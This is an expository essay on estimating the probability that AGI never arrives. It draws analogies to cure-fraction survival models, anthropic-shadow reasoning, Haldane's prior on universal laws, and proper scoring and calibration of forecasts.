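In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) replies that beliefs should depend on the evidence people have, whether or not they could have had different evidence. Thomas imagines Jack, who lives on Earth after many generations in which a supervolcano could have erupted, and Jill, who lives on Mars and has studied Earth's history. Jill would still be alive if an eruption had ended life on Earth, so she can clearly treat Earth's long survival as evidence that such eruptions are rare. Jack knows everything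 about Earth that Jill knows. They differ only in what they know about who they are, which has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt.

Thomas accepts the calculation behind the factor of 5.5 but thinks it leaves out half the evidence. For example, suppose each eruption has a 90% chance of ending life, and Earth has had two eruptions in 22 generations, neither fatal. Jack wants to compare the hypothesis that the chance of an eruption is 1/2 per generation with the hypothesis that it is 1/11.

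- Life is about 79,000 times as likely to survive all 22 generations if the chance is 1/11.
- Given that life survived, finding exactly two eruptions is about 15 times as likely if the chance is 1/2. Survivors on such a dangerous planet would have to have been lucky and had few eruptions, whereas survivors on the safer one would usually find none.

Dividing 79,000 by 15 gives odds of more than 5,000 to 1 in favour of 1/11, the exact frequency in the record. Ćirković and colleagues' correction reflects the factor of 15 but not the much larger factor from survival.

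How an observer chose what to observe can also affect whether survival is evidence. Thomas describes a researcher who looks for ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, since the researcher would have found living centenarians anyway. But if the researcher had picked ten young people at random and all ten had lived to 100, that would be good evidence. A forecaster who writes down probabilities in 2026 and is still alive in 2076 seems closer to the second case, because they picked the planet before knowing whether it would survive.

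Thomas's reply seems right, but it requires Jack and Jill to match their credences to the known chances in the ordinary way. Some philosophers dispute this because they think the number of people who will ever exist should affect those credences. Thomas acknowledges the disagreement and argues that we shouldn't have to settle it before using ordinary reasoning about coins and volcanoes.

The objection applies only to events that leave no observers. People would survive a ban and know about it, so 50 years without one is straightforward evidence that bans are unlikely. If the uncertain hazard in the example were the hazard of a permanent ban, even someone who agreed with Ćirković and colleagues should lower q from 27% to 17%.

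## What a single event can reveal about the probability of never

In every calculation so far, the forecaster has started with a value of q and updated it. Cancer researchers don't need a starting value for π, because they can estimate it from their patients' data. They use the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under each possible value of an unknown quantity. The maximum likelihood estimate is the value that makes the data most probable.

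### Sixty relapses and forty survivors

A patient who relapses at time t must be uncured, which has probability 1 − π, and must relapse at that particular time, which has a density f_u(t) among the uncured. A patient who is still well when last seen, at time c, is either cured or still waiting. If the patients are independent, the likelihood is the product of

- (1 − π)f_u(t) for every patient who relapsed, and
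- π + (1 − π)S_u(c) for every patient who did not.

Suppose that 60 of 100 patients relapse and the other 40 are still healthy long after the last plausible relapse. S_u(c) is then practically zero for those 40, and the part of the likelihood that depends on π is (1 − π)⁶⁰π⁴⁰, which is highest at π = 0.40. The standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6/100), or about 0.05, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.30 to 0.50. The data would be about 35,000 times less likely with a cure fraction of 0.20 than with one of 0.40. With 10,000 patients in the same proportions, the standard error would be 0.005.

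In practice S_u is also unknown, and computers usually estimate it and π with the EM algorithm, a two-step procedure that *A multiple imputation approach to distinguish curative from life-prolonging effects* (2024) describes. The computer starts with a guess at π and calculates each patient's probability of being cured. It then takes the average of these probabilities as the new π, re-estimates S_u, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. In this example, the 60 relapsed patients have a probability of 0 and the other 40 have a probability close to 1, so the average is about 0.40 whatever the first guess was.

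### Whether the study was long enough

The estimate is much worse if the study ends early. Suppose researchers follow 1,000 patients for only ten years and see 145 relapses. If the uncured have a constant hazard, at least three very different cure fractions fit this result.

| Cure fraction | Yearly hazard of the uncured | Expected relapses in 5 years | Expected relapses in 10 years | Still well after 100 years |
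|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.016 | 75 | 145 | 21% |
| 20% | 0.020 | 76 | 145 | 31% |
| 50% | 0.034 | 79 | 145 | 52% |

A difference of four relapses among 1,000 patients could easily be chance, so ten years of data can't tell us which row is right.

A quantity is identifiable if data could in principle determine its value. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues distinguish two senses of this for cure models. The first is a property of the formula, which is identifiable if no two combinations of π and S_u produce exactly the same curve for all time. The usual families of curves, such as the Weibull and the lognormal, meet this condition, and the three rows above do eventually separate.

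The other sense concerns the data. Follow-up must last at least as long as the longest time an uncured patient could take to relapse. Statisticians call this sufficient follow-up. Dobler and Musta (2023) point out in *A two-sample comparison of mean survival times of uncured sub-populations* that if follow-up is shorter than this and nothing is known about the shape of S_u, a relapse after the study ends looks the same as no relapse ever.

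Since the 1990s, statisticians have tried to test whether a study followed patients for long enough. The oldest test, by Maller and Zhou, uses the gap between the last relapse and the last observation. If patients are still relapsing when the study closes, this gap should be short, so a long one suggests that the relapses are over. But the test too often leads researchers to conclude that they have waited long enough. Yuen and Musta (2024), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction*, found the same fault in a newer version of the test when they tried it on simulated patients.

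Yuen and Musta also think the condition itself is too strict. It requires a date after which a relapse is impossible, and few cancers have one. They propose to call follow-up sufficient if only a small share of the uncured, such as 1%, would relapse after the study ends. Their test assumes that relapses become steadily rarer towards the end, and checks whether they have become rare enough. The researcher has to use medical knowledge to supply a date by which relapses will practically have stopped. The test works less well when most patients are cured, because there are few relapses to learn from.

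A study can also be long enough for the patients as a whole but too short for some of them, such as those with a slow-growing type of tumour. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates* (2025) offers tests of whether the study is long enough for every group.

Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026), in *A Parametric Framework for Assessing and Estimating Sufficient Follow-up Time*, calculate how much longer a study should run. One of their criteria is the share of uncured patients who have yet to relapse. With a hazard of 0.02 a year, it takes ln(100)/0.02, or about 230 years, for that share to fall to 1%. Such calculations extend a fitted curve beyond the data, so they are reliable only if the curve keeps its shape. *Nonparametric estimation of conditional cure models for heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) instead corrects the estimated cure fraction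 for a study that ended too soon, but this also requires an assumption about the unobserved part of the curve.

None of these tests can be applied to AGI. Its Kaplan–Meier curve has been a perfect plateau at 1 since 1956, but the tests need an arrival from which to measure a gap, or recent arrivals that could be getting rarer, and there have been no arrivals.

### A sample of one

While we are still waiting for AGI, the likelihood has only one term:

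L(q) = q + (1 − q)S_u(t) = S_u(t) + q × (1 − S_u(t)).

Before AGI arrives, the likelihood rises linearly from S_u(t) at q = 0 to 1 at q = 1, so the maximum likelihood estimate of q is 100%, whether we have waited a month or a thousand years. If AGI arrives at time t, the likelihood becomes (1 − q)f_u(t), which is highest at q = 0, so the estimate drops directly to 0%.

The EM algorithm shows what goes wrong when q, the probability of never, is estimated from a single event. If the event hasn't happened after 50 years with a hazard of 0.02, a first guess of q = 20% gives an updated probability of 40%. A forecaster who uses Bayes' theorem stops there, having counted the 50 years once. The algorithm uses 40% as its next guess and counts the same 50 years again, which gives 65%, then 83%, 93% and eventually 100%. This doesn't happen with 100 patients, because the ones who relapsed hold the average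 probability down.

This calculation even assumes that we know S_u, though we can learn very little about it from a single wait. If AGI were certain to arrive in the year 5000, its absence today would also be certain, so that hypothesis has the same likelihood as "never".

The data alone therefore give no useful estimate of q, and the answer always depends on the prior, the forecaster's probability before seeing the data. Priors matter much less when there are many patients. Suppose one doctor expects a cure fraction of 20%, with a Beta(2, 8) prior, and another expects 80%, with a Beta(8, 2) prior. After the 100 patients above, their mean estimates are 38% and 44%. After 10,000 patients in the same proportions, both are about 40%.

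Suppose two forecasters start with q = 20% and q = 80%. After 50 years without AGI, they are at 40% and 92%. The second forecaster's odds on "never" were 16 times the first's at the start, and they still are. As long as the two agree about S_u, this ratio will stay at 16 until AGI arrives, when both values of q fall to zero. Progress in AI wouldn't change the ratio either if they agreed about how strong that evidence was.

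### Never and very late

A forecaster could try to avoid choosing a prior for "never" by spreading all of the probability over future dates. Davidson's model without a weight on impossibility does this. With a first-year probability of 1/100, the chance of success in the year after 64 failures is 1/164, then 1/165 if that year fails too, and so on. The probability of at least m more years without AGI is

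163/164 × 164/165 × … × (162 + m)/(163 + m) = 163/(163 + m).

For m = 1,000 this is 163/1,163, or 14%, and it approaches zero as m grows. So this forecaster thinks there is a reasonable chance that AGI will take more than another thousand years, but is certain that it will arrive eventually. That certainty comes entirely from leaving out the possibility of "never", and no evidence supports it.

If the forecaster had instead put 20% on impossibility at the start, the 64 failures would raise that to 29%. The probability of at least 1,000 more years would then be 0.29 + 0.71 × 0.14, or 39%.

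| Further years without AGI | Probability with no weight on "impossible" | Probability with an initial 20% on "impossible" |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 91.1% | 93.7% |
| 100 | 62% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 39% |
| 10,000 | 1.6% | 30% |
| No limit | 0% | 29% |

The two forecasts differ completely about the distant future, but they give AGI similar chances of arriving in the next 16 years. The forecast that allows for impossibility gives it 6.3%, and the other gives it 8.9%. If AGI doesn't arrive in that time, the first forecast will have given the actual outcome 1.03 times as much probability as the second (93.7% against 91.1%). If it does arrive, the second will have given the outcome 1.4 times as much as the first. Neither ratio is large enough to persuade anyone to change their mind about whether a forecast should allow for "never".

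In *Mr. von Wright on the Logic of Induction*, the philosopher C. D. Broad (1944) compares a bag that contains only white counters with one that contains an enormous number of counters, very few of which are not white. Suppose one counter in a million in the second bag is black, and you put each counter back after drawing it. You would have a 99.99% chance of drawing 64 white counters in a row from that bag, so such a run would give you almost no evidence about which bag you have.

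The number of years needed to tell "never" from "late" depends on how late AGI would otherwise arrive. In Davidson's model, if the alternative to "never" is a first-year probability of 1/100, it takes 891 years without AGI for the odds on "never" to become ten times as high. It takes about 9,000 years if the first-year probability is 1/1,000, and about 90,000 if it is 1/10,000.

### A probability for a universal law

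"AGI never arrives" means that every year of research ends without AGI, which has the form of a universal law. Philosophers and statisticians have long worried about the probability of such laws. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, quote an example that Augustus De Morgan published in 1847. If 100 cases have all followed a rule and 1,000 remain, Laplace's method gives odds of 1,000 to 101 against the rule holding in all the rest. De Morgan remarked that this kind of result was "at variance with all our notions". Davidson's model has the same structure, and gives odds of 1,000 to 163 against another thousand years without AGI.

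In 1918 Broad showed that on Laplace's method, if a class has N members and the m you have checked all follow a rule, the probability that all N do is (m + 1)/(N + 1). So you couldn't be confident that any rule held for a whole class until you had checked nearly every member. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys later called this preposterous, since it meant that nobody could be reasonably sure that apple trees would always bear apples.

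Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch solved this problem in three articles between 1919 and 1923. According to *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2015), Jeffreys and Wrinch were the first to give the law itself a positive prior probability, which did not shrink as the number of cases grew. They also derived the odds form of Bayes' theorem in the same work.

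In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane put the idea into a formula. Give the law a probability k, and spread the other 1 − k evenly over every possible frequency of exceptions. After n cases without an exception, the probability of the law is

(n + 1)k/(nk + 1).

With k = 1/2 this simplifies to (n + 1)/(n + 2), as *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) shows. Ten favourable cases raise the law's probability from 50% to 92%, and a thousand raise it to 99.9%, but no finite number raises it to 100%.

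Davidson's 20% on impossibility is a k of this kind. Wagenmakers and colleagues give a general version in which n favourable cases multiply the odds on the law by n/α + 1, where a larger α means that exceptions would be rarer if the law were false. A first-year probability of 1/100 gives α = 99. Sixty-four years without AGI then multiply the odds by 1.65, which raises 20% to 29%, the figure in Davidson's table. Laplace's even spread gives α = 1, and the same 64 years multiply the odds by 65. A forecaster who gave "never" 20% and spread the rest as Laplace did would have been 94% sure by 2020 that AGI was impossible. That is absurd, because it assumes that AGI, if possible, had an even chance of arriving in the first year. The forecaster needs to give "never" its own weight, but also has to choose the rest of the prior carefully.

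The formula also doesn't help to choose k. Haldane's best example was a plant, *Primula sinensis*, with twelve pairs of chromosomes of about the same size. Two genes picked at random lie on different chromosomes 11/12 of the time, and offspring then get a new combination of them exactly half the time. If the genes share a chromosome, the rate is lower. Haldane could therefore use the chromosome count to set his starting probability of "exactly half" at 11/12. He calculated that 160 new combinations in 400 seedlings would reduce it to 2.8%. A forecaster has nothing similar to count when choosing k for AGI.

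The prior weight has to go on the statement that AGI never arrives, not on a long-run frequency of zero. Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that a rule can hold in 100% of cases in the long run and still have exceptions, if there are few enough of them. AGI can arrive for the first time only once, so over an endless run of years the frequency of first arrivals would be zero whether or not AGI arrived.

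### What a wait can refute

AGI's arrival would refute the claim that it will never arrive and prove the claim that it eventually will, but no finite wait without AGI could settle either claim. The same is true of whether anyone will ever find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

A conventional significance test doesn't get around this. Suppose a statistician rejects any hypothesis that gives the observed wait a probability below 5%. A constant hazard of 0.02 a year would fail the test after 150 years without AGI. But a hazard of 0.002 would give the same wait a probability of 74%, so the statistician could reject the higher hazard without rejecting the claim that AGI will eventually arrive.

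Believers in AGI can make their view easier to test by committing to a schedule in advance. Suppose someone says that AGI, if it ever arrives, has a 95% chance of arriving by 2100. If it hasn't arrived by then, their odds on "never" should increase by a factor of 20, unless they are allowed to switch to a slower schedule.

### Scores that stop at a date

Many forecasting sites score people by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. For questions about dates, Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a version that uses the logarithm of the forecast's probability density on the date the event happened. "Never" is not a date, and a site has to close the question at some point to score anyone within a human lifetime.

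The last possible date on one Metaculus (2022) question, about when the site's algorithm would break the record for its worst prediction, was in December 2039. Forecasters put 10.2% on anything later, a single figure that covers 2040, the year 3000 and never.

Suppose one forecaster gives AGI an 80% probability of arriving by 2100 and a 20% probability of never arriving. Another gives the same probabilities to every date up to 2100, but puts the remaining 20% on the following century. Their scores will be the same whatever happens by the end of 2100. If AGI arrives in 2050, both are scored on the same probability for that date, and if it hasn't arrived by the end of 2100, each gets ln 0.2, or −1.61.

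The logarithmic score is "proper", which means forecasters can expect to score best by reporting what they believe. But this gives them no reason to distinguish honestly between outcomes that are scored the same. For example, a forecaster who thinks AGI will arrive in 2150 would get the same score by saying "never".

Medical studies that stop at a fixed date have a similar problem. In an example from Dobler and Musta, one treatment cures 20% of patients and the rest live 24 months on average, while another cures nobody but patients live 60 months on average. If researchers compare average survival over 120 months, a cured patient counts as surviving 120 months, and average survival is 16.8 months longer with the treatment that cures nobody. Over 240 months, it is 7.2 months longer with the treatment that cures some patients. The patients are the same in both comparisons, but the shorter one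 leaves out any survival after 120 months.

Even when two forecasts differ before the closing date, it may take a long time to tell from their scores which is better. If Davidson's 6.3% is right and 8.9% is wrong, it would take about 500 independent questions with the same two forecasts, on average, to produce evidence of 10 to 1 in favour of 6.3%, and AGI provides only one such question.

### A hundred forecasts of "never"

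We can learn more from a forecaster who makes many such forecasts about different events. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they give a 20% probability happen about 20% of the time. Some forecasts of "never" do get settled. For example, we will know whether a certain politician will ever be president once they are elected or die.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% probability of "never" to each of 100 such events, and the events don't share unknown obstacles. If the forecaster is well calibrated, about 20 of them should never happen, give or take 4. If 40 never happen, the forecaster was too confident that things would happen. We can now estimate the share of "nevers" with the same calculation as for the 60 relapses and 40 survivors, using the forecasts as the population.

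The problem of follow-up returns for open-ended events such as inventions. Suppose the forecaster uses the mixture formula for 100 inventions, with q = 0.2 and a hazard of 0.02 a year for the rest. Another forecaster thinks all 100 will eventually arrive, with a hazard of 0.014 a year.

| Year | Expected to be missing if q = 0.2 | Expected to be missing if q = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49 | 49 |
| 100 | 31 | 24 |
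| 200 | 21 | 6 |

After 50 years both forecasters look perfectly calibrated. After a century the gap is seven inventions, which could still be luck. The count would clearly favour one of them only after about two centuries.

A good record also doesn't show that 20% was the best probability for any particular event. Suppose 20 of the 100 inventions break a law of physics and the other 80 are routine. A forecaster who can't tell them apart and gives each a 20% chance of never arriving will be perfectly calibrated. So will a physicist who says 100% for the 20 and 0% for the 80, but the physicist's forecasts are far more useful. AGI could belong to either group, and we can't learn which from the first forecaster's record.

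A forecaster's record may not carry over to AGI at all. The forecasts we can settle within a few decades concern events with a natural deadline, and AGI doesn't have one. A person might judge political careers very well and still have no idea how to judge whether a machine can do every kind of mental work. A good record is still some reason to trust the forecaster's judgement, and a stronger one if it includes technologies that people once thought impossible.

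If AGI arrives, the forecaster's record will go from 20 "nevers" in 100 cases to 20 in 101. The forecaster gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving, so its arrival would not show that the 20% chance of "never" was a mistake.
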